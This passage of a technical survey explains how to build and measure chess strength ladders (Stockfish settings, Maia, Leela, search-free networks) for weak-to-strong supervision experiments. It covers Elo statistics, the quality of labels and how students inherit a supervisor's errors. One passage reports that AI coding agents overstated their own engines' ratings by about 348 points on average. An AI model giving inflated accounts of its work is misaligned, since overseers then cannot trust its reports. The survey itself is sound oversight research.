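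They then wrote rules for some of the features and checked them against real positions. A feature for the opponent's knights was active only on squares that held one. A more complicated feature, for squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate, matched its rule 67% of the time. They could also measure how much a feature contributed to the probability of a move by switching it off and running the rest of the network as usual.

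In one of their examples, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, but gave a different check 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to features that put too much weight on the defensive role of one of White's pawns. Similar analysis could help show whether a student has changed its assessment of a position or only its final choice, since a smaller Leela network has found a winning move internally and then overridden it in its last layer. The method is still laborious, and explaining one position does not show how common that kind of error is.

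### How search-free players go wrong

Without search, a network is least reliable when a position requires a long exact sequence of moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on forced checkmates of different lengths and counted a position as solved only if every move BT4 played preserved the forced mate.

| Length of the forced mate | Solved by BT4 |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
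| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

The chess masters who reviewed the games of DeepMind's largest network found a similar weakness. Most of the network's losses to other programs came from a single tactical mistake that the opponent exploited. The network played ambitiously and often gave up pieces for long-term advantages, which worked well against people.

The DeepMind networks also had trouble finishing games they had already won. Their training labels treat all forced mates alike, so nothing favours the quickest one. In one game, the smallest network could have mated in three moves but chose a mate in five. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it might have switched plans again on the next turn. Each delay is harmless in itself but gives the network another chance to make a mistake, and some won games ended in a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues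 worked around this with Stockfish. If the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. This fix means the player is no longer entirely search-free, so an experimenter should report whether the fix was on during the rating games and keep the same setting in the experiment.

Leela's networks avoid some of this by choosing the top move, but sampling can bring the problem back. In one endgame, BT4 gave the only immediate checkmate a probability of 68.7% and a harmless check 26.6%. Plain sampling would miss the mate almost a third of the time. The temperature rule based on the predicted result raised the chance of playing the mate to nearly 100%.

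Repetition causes a related problem. A game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the DeepMind networks receive only the current position, with no record of whether it has occurred before. Ruoss and colleagues had the program check whether a move would complete a third repetition and, if so, set its winning chance to 50%. This prevents the network from repeating by accident on the next move, but not from entering a line where the opponent can force a repetition. Leela-CF also receives the previous seven positions, with a marker for each one that has been repeated. It loses this information if an experimenter compares the two families on isolated positions.

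A player that always chooses its top move is predictable, like the Maia bots. An opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it, and a student trained against such a player could learn to do the same without becoming stronger in general. On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added a little randomness to the first five moves of each game, but they could not rule out that regular opponents would find weaknesses. Miłosz and colleagues started their matches from a book of slightly unbalanced positions, which varied the games and reduced draws. They played each position twice, with the colours reversed the second time.

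These ratings apply to ordinary chess positions. DeepMind's smallest network had a Lichess rating of 2054 in normal chess, but only 1539 in a version where the pieces start in random order on the back row. The rules for moving the pieces are almost the same, so most of the 515-point drop must come from unfamiliar positions. If the test set contains artificial or unusual positions, a search-free student may be much weaker on it than its rating suggests, and the experimenter has to measure the capability gap again on such positions.

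## Measuring the real gap between two players

Matches between the players give measured ratings to use in place of their nominal strengths. The experimenter also has to measure how good each player's answers are as labels, because a player can win matches and still be a mediocre labeller.

### Running the matches

Each player has to play at the same strength in every game. For an engine with search, a fixed node budget achieves this. Under a time limit, the results can change a lot. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish 15.1 play itself at 10 milliseconds per move, first on a shared server and then on a laptop. At the lowest strength setting, draws rose from 1.1% of games on the server to 18.8% on the laptop, while at the middle setting they stayed at about 13%. The laptop games also used newly written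 match software, so the computer may not be the only cause.

Players that always choose their top move need varied openings, but Stockfish at reduced strength varies its play without them. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) ran 100,000 games and found nearly that many different positions after White's tenth move. Prepared openings are still useful because they let every pair of players start from the same positions and play each one twice with the colours swapped.

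Stockfish's testing system, described in its *Fishtest Mathematics*, treats those two games as one result, scored from 0 to 2 in steps of one half. If an opening is winning for White, each player wins once and the pair is a tie. Counting the games separately would treat the win and the loss as random variation and make the margin of error too wide. Scoring by pairs therefore needs substantially fewer games for the same precision.

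The openings also affect the size of the gap. Top engines mostly draw from balanced positions, and Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly stronger, but the Elo formula puts its lead at only about 60 points. Openings that favour one side produce fewer draws and larger gaps.

Ideally, every player plays every other. Ruoss and colleagues played 400 games for each pair among 11 players, 22,000 in all. A ladder of eight players has 28 pairs and would need 11,200 games at that rate, which is feasible for networks without search and for engines with small node budgets. The experimenter should fix the number of games in advance. Stopping a match as soon as one side looks clearly better tends to overstate the gap, because the stop often comes during a lucky run.

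### From a score to a rating gap

Flick and colleagues played 400 games between Stockfish's 2500 setting and its lowest one. The 2500 setting won 369, drew 13 and lost 18, so its score was

s = (369 + 13/2) / 400 = 0.93875

Turning the Elo formula around gives the gap:

gap = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)) = 474 points

The margin of error depends on how much the results of single games vary. Their variance is the average of the squared results minus the square of the average:

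v = (369 × 1² + 13 × 0.5²) / 400 − s² = 0.0494

The standard error of the score is √(v / 400), or 0.0111. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 91.7% to 96.1%. These scores correspond to Elo gaps of 417 and 555 points.

The interval reaches 57 points below the estimate but 81 above it, because each extra percentage point of score is worth more Elo as the score approaches 100%. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, give an approximation for the standard error of the gap itself:

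SE = 400 / (ln 10 × √(N × s × (1 − s)))

where N is the number of games. The table applies it to a match of 400 games. The last column shows how far the estimate falls if one win becomes a loss.

| Score | Estimated gap | 95% margin | Effect of one more loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | ±34 | 2 points |
| 75% | 191 | ±39 | 2 points |
| 90% | 382 | ±57 | 5 points |
| 95% | 512 | ±78 | 9 points |
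| 99% | 798 | ±171 | 39 points |

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on the gap between two players. Stockfish's 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest setting. A player with an expected score of 98.5% would win all 200 less than 5% of the time, so the gap is probably more than about 730 points.

Rating limits from short matches are less reliable. Acher and Jézéquel tested an engine written in Ruby that lost every game to their five reference players, which seemed to put its rating below 1349. When they included its games against many other engines, its estimated rating was 1753 ± 55.

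Intermediate players make wide gaps easier to measure. If two players are 800 points apart, 400 games between them measure the gap to within about 170 points. If a third player halfway between them instead plays 200 games against each, the margin falls to about 120 points, provided the two smaller gaps add up to the large one. Acher and Jézéquel added matches against Stockfish opponents chosen so that the expected score was between 30% and 70%. One Stockfish setting had received a rating of 5952 from one-sided results against a single opponent. Adding results against eight more engines changed its rating to 2262 ± 189.

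Programs such as BayesElo, which Ruoss and colleagues used, and Ordo, which VandeVondele used for the 2019 Stockfish scale, fit one rating per player to all the matches. In the simplest version, the program looks for the ratings that make the results most likely, by maximizing the sum over all pairs of

S_ij × log(E_ij) + S_ji × log(E_ji)

where S_ij is the number of points player i scored against player j and E_ij is the expected score per game. At the maximum, each player's predicted total of points equals its actual total. Fixing the rating of one known player anchors the others. For the error bars, the experimenter can draw pairs of games at random from the results, with repetition, fit the ratings again and see how much they move. Acher and Jézéquel did this 200 times.

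If a player loses every game, its rating has no lower bound. Two of their engines drifted below −3000 for this reason. Adding a player that makes random legal moves to the bottom of the ladder would prevent this, as long as the weak players win some but not all of their games against it.

To rate a student that joins later, the experimenter can hold the existing ratings fixed and find the rating at which the student's expected total score matches its actual one. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rates language models against chess engines in this way.

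### Three settings that do not fit on one scale

The 400-game match was one of three that Flick and colleagues reported in October 2026. They requested UCI_Elo settings of 1320, 2000 and 2500 in Stockfish 15.1, but the lowest ran at 1350, the minimum in that version. The engine had 10 milliseconds per move, and the players alternated colours. The last column of the table comes from fitting one Elo scale to all 800 games.

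| Match | Games | Wins–draws–losses of the higher setting | Nominal gap | Measured gap | Score | Score predicted by one scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 against lowest | 200 | 200–0–0 | 650 | No estimate | 100% | 91% |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 180–15–5 | 500 | 470 (401 to 577) | 93.8% | 85% |
| 2500 against lowest | 400 | 369–13–18 | 1,150 | 474 (417 to 555) | 93.9% | 98% |

Each setting beat the ones below it, so the order was right, but the distances are inconsistent. The 2000 setting did better against the lowest setting than the 2500 setting did. If the 2000 setting is at least 730 points above the lowest and the 2500 setting is another 470 above that, then the 2500 setting is about 1,200 points above the lowest. It should have dropped less than half a point to the lowest setting in 400 games, but it dropped 24.5. A single fitted scale puts the three settings about 405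 and 300 points apart and misses all three scores by more than chance can explain.

All 18 losses were long games that ended in checkmate, averaging 155 half-moves. The 2500 setting also played longer games against the lowest setting than the 2000 setting did, averaging 116 half-moves compared with 74. Flick and colleagues suggest that random move selection may matter more in long games, since each extra move is another chance to throw away a win, but they could not confirm this. The match program also sent only the current position, so the engine could not detect repetitions, which may have made the games longer.

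These conditions were extreme for a scale that the Stockfish developers had calibrated with much more time per move. But the nominal gap also exceeded the real one in a later test with Stockfish 19, which was limited to 3,000 nodes per move. Playing Black at a setting of 2000, the engine scored 64.6% against White at 1800 and 47.0% against White at 2000. The difference between these scores corresponds to about 125 Elo points, compared with the nominal 200. The estimate comes from more than 10,000 games, though they all began from one of 18 prescribed opening variations.

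*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) explains how players can have a clear order and still not fit an Elo scale. The Elo model assumes that rating gaps add up. Suppose player A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. A is favored against both, but in one game against each opponent B can expect 1.40 points and A only 1.10, so the fitted ratings put B first. The paper's alternative gives each player two numbers instead of one, which is enough to rank these three correctly.

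Some players cannot be ranked by strength because their results form a cycle, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) studied such cycles in human play. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), cycles also occur among Go programs, and near-copies of a player can distort everyone's Elo ratings. For example, if each player in a cycle scores 70% against the next, all three get the same rating. Adding four copies of C to the tournament raises B's rating about 160 points above A's, although A still scores 70% against B.

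A ladder made of neighbouring Stockfish settings, or of many checkpoints from one training run, contains many nearly identical players. Comparing the predicted and actual scores of every pair will show where a single rating scale fails. For the pair used in an experiment, a direct match is better evidence of the gap than the difference between their fitted ratings, unless the match was almost entirely one-sided.

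### Compressed gaps and the effect of hardware

In June 2026, Acher and Jézéquel published a calibration of Stockfish 18 that they needed for a different purpose. They had asked AI coding agents to write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages and wanted to rate the results. Their anchors were two engines with public ratings, Rustic at 1820 and Asymptote at 2150. On an Apple laptop, three Stockfish Skill Levels came out as follows:

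| Skill Level | Measured rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1658 | ±126 |
| 10 | 2004 | ±112 |
| 15 | 2325 | ±124 |

The calibration took about an hour and 200 games, so the margins of error are wide. Levels 5 and 10 measured 346 points apart, but if their errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 180 to 510. That is precise enough to confirm the order of the levels but too imprecise for an experiment that varies the gap in steps of 100 or 200 points.

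The UCI_Elo settings overstated the gaps in strength between players. The 2400 setting played at about 2050 and the 2600 setting at about 2150, so a nominal gap of 200 points was really about 100. The 1800 and 2200 settings were about 300 points apart instead of 400. Acher and Jézéquel give no margins of error for these figures, but they considered the scale unreliable enough to use Skill Levels as their references instead.

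They warn that a faster computer makes a fixed Skill Level stronger and that anyone using different hardware has to repeat the calibration. The computer's speed probably matters most when time is very short, since a weakened Stockfish gains little from searching beyond the depth at which it chooses its move.

The coding agents had often rated their own engines by playing against UCI_Elo settings, usually in much faster games. Acher and Jézéquel repeated this procedure for 11 engines, and in nine cases their result was within 150 points of the original claim. But where they could compare their results with ratings from the anchored matches, the results for engines tested against UCI_Elo settings were 348 points too high on average. Repeating a measurement on the same faulty scale reproduces the error, so agreement between the two tests doesn't show that the rating is correct.

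One engine written in C scored 35% against the 2000 setting and 70% against the 2200 setting, as if the higher setting were weaker. It played only 20 games against each, so chance could explain much of the difference. An experimenter who sees such a reversal should have the two settings play each other.

### One player, two ratings

With the same weights, DeepMind's largest search-free network has a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. Comparing a student's rating against people with its supervisor's rating against bots, or vice versa, could therefore misstate the capability gap by about 600 points.

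Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons but do not test which matters most. People usually resign lost positions while bots play on, so the network's difficulty in finishing won games affects its results mainly against bots. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two groups and their ratings may have drifted apart. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

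The gap between two players can also change when they are rated against a different group of engines. In the DeepMind tournament, Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position was rated 77 points above Leela with 400 searches per move. Against bots on Lichess, the same two players were 320 points apart. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a change, since both players' Lichess ratings came from the same system.

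If resignations explain part of the difference, the rules for ending a game affect the measured gap. Many match programs award a win once the engines' evaluations agree that one side is far ahead, and Acher and Jézéquel used such a rule. The rule saves time but hides any trouble a player has finishing games. The experimenter should turn it off if the players will have to finish their games in the later experiment.

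### Scoring the labels themselves

A supervisor that only labels positions doesn't need to win games, but its match rating still depends on the positions it tends to reach, whether it can finish a won game, and above all its worst moves. Accuracy in ordinary positions, like puzzle skill, can diverge from playing strength. DeepMind's small action-value network chose Stockfish's best move in 63.0% of positions and the best-move network chose it in 56.7%, a modest difference for two players almost 500 Elo points apart.

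To measure label quality directly, the experimenter gives every player the same positions and has a much stronger engine score their answers. Accuracy is the share of positions in which the player chooses the engine's best move. The win-probability loss of a move is

loss = win%(best move) − win%(move played)

and its average over all positions is the mean loss. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) uses this definition, with both values taken from the same starting position. *LLM CHESS* instead subtracts the winning chance after the move from the chance before it. With an engine search, the second evaluation starts one half-move later and may notice something new, so a good move can appear to raise the winning chance. For comparing supervisors, it is cleaner to evaluate the best move and the played move with the same number of nodes.

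Suppose one supervisor finds the best move in 60% of positions, and each of its other moves lowers its win probability by 2 percentage points. A second supervisor finds the best move in 75% of positions, but each of its mistakes lowers its win probability by 20 points.

| Supervisor | Accuracy | Average cost of a mistake | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| Second | 75% | 20 points | 5.0 points |

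The second supervisor gives more correct labels, but the first would probably beat it in a match. The second may be better for a student that copies single moves and is tested on exact matches, and the first for a student that has to play games. Reporting only one of the two measures would hide this choice. The mean can also hide a few large errors among many small ones, so it helps to report the share of moves that lose more than 20 points, the level above which *Hallucinations on the Board* treats a move as clearly bad.

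If the supervisor scores every legal move, the experimenter can also compare its full ranking of moves with the engine's. Ruoss and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The action-value network reached 0.259 and the best-move network 0.116, which separated the two networks more clearly than their accuracy did.

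These averages depend on which positions are in the set. If most positions have several good moves, a weak supervisor can look nearly as good as a strong one. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* examined millions of human moves in positions with up to six pieces and found that a position's difficulty predicted mistakes far better than the player's rating or the time available. Its basic measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that worsen the result under perfect play. A position with 20 legal moves, 18 of them blunders, has a blunder potential of 90%. For positions outside the tablebases, the experimenter can instead count the moves that lose more than 10 percentage points of winning chance.

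Flick and colleagues propose a related index for a future study. It combines the number of moves within half a pawn of the best, how often only one move is that good, and how much worse the second-best move is. Neither measure uses the answers of the players under test. *Hallucinations on the Board* selected critical positions where Maia-2 predicted an inaccuracy or a mistake, which is a reasonable way to find positions that people get wrong. This method would be circular if Maia-2 were also the supervisor, because the test would then consist largely of its own mistakes.

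With 2,000 positions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Splitting the positions evenly into four levels of difficulty doubles the margin within each level, so the full set has to be large enough to keep the margin acceptable in the smallest group. Taking one position from each game avoids counting nearly the same problem several times. When two players answer the same positions, the experimenter can calculate the margin from the difference between their scores on each position, which is usually more precise than comparing two separate averages.

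A description of a weak-strong pair should include both the match result, which shows how the players compare over whole games, and the accuracy and mean loss, which describe the labels the student will receive. Monroe and colleagues likewise compared versions of their network by Elo, puzzle accuracy and the accuracy of its policy and value outputs.

### What to publish with a ladder

- The exact version and settings of every player, including node limits, temperature, position history and hash size, and the hardware if any player has a time limit.
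- The openings, the colour swaps, and the rules for resignations, draws and very long games.
- Wins, draws and losses for every pair, with the game records if possible.
- The rating program, the anchor and its source, the margins of error, and any pairs whose results do not fit the ratings.
- Accuracy and mean win-probability loss at each level of difficulty, together with the positions and the players' answers.
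- The engine that scored those answers, its node budget and the formula that converted its evaluations into winning chances.

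## Checking what kind of weakness has been built

Match results and accuracy measure how weak a supervisor is, but two supervisors with the same scores can fail for different reasons. One may make random errors, while another looks too few moves ahead or misjudges some positions in the same way most human players do. A supervisor can also have the information needed to find the right move and still choose a different one. These differences matter for training because a student filters out some of its supervisor's errors and copies others.

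### Telling the errors apart

Random mistakes are the easiest to detect. The experimenter gives the supervisor the same positions several times, with a new random seed and an empty hash table each time, and counts how often each mistake recurs. A supervisor that sometimes plays random legal moves rarely makes the same mistake twice in a position, whereas a single-threaded search with a fixed node budget repeats every mistake.

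A player whose weakness is shallow calculation makes more errors when it has to look further ahead. Forced checkmates of different lengths are a convenient test. Miłosz and colleagues used them on the search-free Leela network BT4, whose accuracy fell to 58.0% on mates in five. Scoring whole solutions can mislead, because a longer mate gives the player more chances to slip. A player that slips at random on 10% of its moves would solve 90% of mates in one and 59% of mates in five. BT4's near-perfect score on the shortest mates rules out random slips as the explanation for its decline, but in less clear cases it is safer to score only the first move of each solution.

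Testing for human misconceptions requires positions that many people have faced, so that the experimenter can check whether the supervisor's wrong move is also the most common human mistake. Overall agreement is less informative because it also counts agreement on good moves. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues found that Stockfish at depth 1 chose the same move as the 1100 Maia network in 43% of positions and the same move as the 1900 network in 46%, but these figures are weak evidence about shared errors.

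Some endgames offer a sharper test. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* found several common positions where higher-rated players blundered as often as lower-rated ones, and others where they blundered more often. In the second group, models that imitate humans faithfully should also blunder more often as their rating rises.

*Otter* (2026) reports that another network that imitates human players systematically underpredicted blunders. For players rated below 1100, the network's five most probable moves included the human's choice in 86% of positions, so many of the moves it missed were still near the top of its list, and it would sometimes play them if it sampled its moves.

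### Which errors a student copies

Training can work like a vote, removing scattered mistakes and keeping common ones. But a student can also filter out errors that aren't random. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows in a theoretical analysis that the outcome depends on which errors the student can represent.

Suppose the supervisor's label for each position is the correct value plus an error. In the simplest case they analyse, the student is a linear model that fits the labels as closely as it can. The supervisor's error then splits into a part e_in, which the student can represent, and a part e_out, which it cannot. With squared errors averaged over all positions,

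supervisor's error = |e_in|² + |e_out|²

student's error = A + |e_in|²

where A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The student copies e_in in full and filters out e_out, so it beats its supervisor whenever |e_out|² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

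A depth-limited engine may overlook a tactic in one position and play correctly in a nearly identical one. If the student cannot tell the two positions apart, it cannot learn the mistake as an exception, and it may learn the correct move for both. If a weak evaluation network consistently overrates a certain kind of attack, a student that recognizes the attack will probably learn to overrate it too. A more capable student can represent more of its supervisor's errors, so it could copy more of them.

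The formulas are exact only for this simple student, and a chess network that learns to choose moves is more complicated. The distinction still suggests a useful test. For a supervisor that scores moves, the experimenter can subtract the gold scores from the supervisor's and train a copy of the student to predict the differences. If the copy correctly predicts an error on new positions, the real student could learn that error too.

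This test needs gold labels, and Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can replace them in general. They construct two cases in which each supervisor gives the same labels in both and only the hidden correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other. In chess, a strong engine can easily supply the correct answers.

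A supervisor's lack of knowledge also does not always limit the student. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analysed a simple model in which the student learned the easy features of a task from its supervisor and relied on its own earlier training for harder features that the supervisor could not capture.

### What Maia-2 retains at a low rating

Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating and takes the rating as an input. A low rating might remove information about threats from the model's internal states, or it might leave that information there but change how the model uses it to choose a move. In November 2026, Jiao and colleagues published a study that tried to distinguish these possibilities.

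They ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess games at all 11 of its rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 chose an inferior move at low ratings, then switched to Stockfish's best move at some rating and chose it at every higher one. They then kept only the positions where the move at the lowest setting was a blunder that reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which left about 1.15 million.

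Next they defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can check from the board. Of these, 128 concern individual squares, such as whether a player's piece on d5 has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, exposed kings and open files. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's moves at low ratings failed to deal with at least one concept that its moves at high ratings handled correctly.

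To test whether the network still encoded these concepts, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a concept is present using only the network's internal state, in this case 1,024 numbers. They trained a separate probe for each concept and rating at each of two points in the network. On an equal mix of positions with and without the concept, the probes were about 96% accurate at both points. A concept's accuracy typically varied little across ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network encodes the concepts in much the same form at every rating.

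The researchers then tested whether this information could produce better moves. Maia-2's output layer, which contains 8.2% of its parameters, turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they separately retrained this layer to choose the best move and left the rest of the network unchanged.

In another experiment, called feature steering, they did not retrain the network. They split part of its internal activity into many features, found the ones most closely associated with each concept, and amplified them while the network chose its move. The table shows how often each version found the best move in new positions.

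| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Feature steering | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

At the settings where Maia-2 originally chose an inferior move, retraining reduced the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%. The improvement did not depend on training with low-rated states. An output layer trained only on states from the highest setting still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. Amplifying random features raised accuracy there to only 16.3%, so the effect of steering came mainly from the chosen features. The probes were about as accurate after steering as before.

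These results are good evidence that a low setting can stop the network from acting on knowledge it still has. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary play, because the positions were chosen so that the original network is wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest. In ordinary test positions, changing the player's rating changes Maia-2's move at most 22% of the time.

The retrained layers were also specialized. On positions chosen for other concepts, they did worse on average than the original network at every setting from 1200 up. The 82.8% figure comes from pairing each position with the layer for its own concept, so the researchers had already identified what mattered in the position. The figure is therefore not evidence that Maia-2 at a low setting contains a complete strong player that one small change can release.

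All 172 concepts describe the current board, and none requires calculating a sequence of moves. Low rating settings may therefore weaken Maia-2's planning in ways the probes cannot detect. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while steering gives more direct evidence that it can affect the choice of move. Neither experiment locates the original cause of the weak play. The rating enters Maia-2 in earlier layers, and all ratings share the output layer that the researchers retrained.

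### Winning moves that Leela overrides

A network can fail to use its knowledge even when nobody has tried to make it play weakly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first released in 2025, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined T82, a 15-layer Leela network. They switched off all the layers after a chosen layer and passed the result to the part of the network that selects a move. They repeated this for each layer to see how the network's preferred move changed from one layer to the next.

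They collected 8,648 puzzles where the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer, but the full network chose something else. Almost half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it selected.

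The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured safe play too strongly. Just before the final layer, they changed the network's internal state so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

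When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training labels on these puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits, so the training method does not directly explain the error. They think the network learned a preference for safety that works in most games but does harm in rare positions. The final layer is still useful overall, since reading the move one layer earlier lowered the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670.

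The immediate checkmate that BT4 underrated in the study by Lin and colleagues is a similar case. Switching off the feature that detected one of White's pawns raised the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 90.6%. This is a single position, and Sandmann's team changed the internals of only one network. Their puzzles also favour sacrifices far more than normal games do. The two studies show that strong networks can override good moves, but not how much this weakens their ordinary play.

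### How the sources of supervisors compare

The table applies these distinctions to the main ways of making a supervisor. The third column gives expectations based on reasoning, which an experimenter would have to confirm for a particular student.

| Supervisor | Main reason for mistakes | Likely effect on a student | Unused strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish with random legal moves | Random replacement of good moves | Averages away nearly all mistakes | The full engine |
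| Stockfish with a low UCI_Elo | Random choice among moves with shallow scores | Averages away the random choice, copies recurring errors of the shallow search | Results of the longer search |
| Stockfish with a depth or node limit | Important lines lie beyond the search | Filters out isolated oversights, copies those it can recognize | None until someone raises the limit |
| Stockfish with a weaker evaluation network | Misjudges certain kinds of position | Copies most of the misjudgements | Unknown |
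| Separate Maia networks | Slips and shared misconceptions | Averages away slips if the moves are sampled, copies popular mistakes | Unknown |
| Maia-2 at a low rating | The same | The same | Threats that it encodes but ignores |
| Leela without search | Long tactics and excessive caution | Filters out isolated oversights, may copy the caution | Winning moves that later layers override |

Weakened Stockfish, like Maia-2, has unused strength, but of a different kind. At Skill Level 0, the engine chooses its move at depth 1 and then searches deeper. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe it as an engine that can still "see" deeply but often picks the wrong candidate. The evaluations the engine prints during the deeper search are those of a much stronger player, so an experimenter who collects them instead of the moves will get labels far better than the setting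 suggests.

### When unused knowledge matters

Many oversight experiments need a supervisor that stands in for a person who lacks some knowledge. Maia-2 at a low skill setting may make the same mistakes as that person while still encoding the threats that its moves fail to address. If the experimenter gives the model's internal states to the student, or uses them to estimate the supervisor's confidence, the student may receive information that the person could not provide.

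Fine-tuning carries a similar risk. Suppose an experimenter adapts Maia-2 to choose between two proposed moves instead of playing its own. Training it on correct answers could teach the new output to use information about threats that did not affect its low-rated moves. The supervisor would then be stronger at the task the experiment needs it to do badly, and its original rating would no longer describe it. The experimenter therefore has to measure its strength again after any such change.

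In simpler experiments, where the student receives only the supervisor's chosen moves, nothing else inside the supervisor can affect the student. A supervisor that lacks knowledge and one that ignores it produce the same training data if they choose the same moves in the same positions. The experimenter therefore needs to check that the supervisor makes the right kinds of mistakes, but does not need to know what its internal states contain.

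The reply is weaker when the labels include a probability for every move. When BT4 chose a wrong move, the right one was usually its second choice. A label with only the top move omits this information, but the full probabilities include it. Maia-2's probabilities instead estimate what share of players at a given rating would choose each move. A 22% probability for a checkmate may be a reasonable estimate for the group, but a single player who missed the mate could not have supplied it.

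Where hidden knowledge would affect the experiment, a separately trained weak network is a better choice. Each of the nine original Maia networks learned from players in one rating band, so the 1100 network has no higher setting that would recover stronger moves. Early versions of Leela are another option, but they play much less like humans. The weakest version that McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested matched at most 26% of human moves. An experimenter can also train a small network on games that leave out a certain kind of position, which gives more control over what the network could have learned.

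Separate training does not guarantee that a network lacks the knowledge. To predict how often players rated 1100 respond to a threat, a network probably has to encode the threat in some form. The experimenter can test this by retraining the output layer on gold labels and measuring the network's accuracy on new positions. Repeating this with an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the improvement comes from the retraining. If the supervisor improves little more than the untrained network, its weakness is more likely to come from missing knowledge, at least for the kinds of position in the test.

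## Training a student on a graded supervisor's labels

Once the experimenter knows how strong each supervisor is and what mistakes it makes, the supervisor can label positions for a stronger student to learn from. This design comes from a chess experiment that Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2023, using language models of different sizes.

### OpenAI's chess experiment

The positions came from Lichess puzzles, each with a starting position and a best line of play. The models had to give only the first move of that line. Their prompt was the text of the game up to the starting position, a format that appeared in their pretraining data. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

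Each supervisor first trained on the correct answers to 50,000 puzzles. It then labelled each of another 50,000 puzzles with its most probable move, and the student trained on these labels. Every run went through its puzzles five times, with no early stopping. A model's score was the share of 5,000 new puzzles for which it gave the right move.

Students usually beat their supervisors, but the PGR depended heavily on the gap between the two. It could exceed 40% when the gap was small. With the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and larger students did hardly any better than smaller ones. For a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Part of the fall occurs because a student whose accuracy stays flat recovers a smaller share of the gap as its ceiling rises. But accuracy itself may also have fallen for the largest students, which the rising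 ceiling would not explain.

Some students did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The larger models could already solve a fair number of puzzles because their pretraining data included chess games, though only those by players rated 1800 or higher. Training on labels from a much weaker supervisor sometimes reduced that ability. The PGR does not measure this loss because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with its own performance before puzzle training.

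Dividing the large gap between supervisor and student into three smaller ones worked better. The supervisor trained a somewhat larger model, that model trained a still larger one, and that one labelled puzzles for the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. This method, called bootstrapping, raised the PGR most for the largest students, and accuracy again rose with student size. A strength ladder would suit bootstrapping well because it already includes models of intermediate strength.

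Discarding doubtful labels helped less. When about 60% of the labels were right, keeping only the 5% to 20% in which the supervisor was most confident improved the student, but it did not when 70% to 80% were right.

### What later studies have tried

As of December 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have used Maia, a strength-limited engine or a search-free network as the supervisor in an experiment of this kind. Several studies are partly similar. *UniMaia* (2026) trains an added module on human moves while keeping a strong Leela network frozen, so a strong model learns from weaker players, but the aim is to imitate them. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) uses Maia 1100 as a weak reference for judging moves and Stockfish 14 as a strong one, but trains no model on either. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026),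 students outperformed the language model that wrote their training explanations, but those explanations also drew on symbolic chess expertise, so the supervision was stronger than the language model alone.

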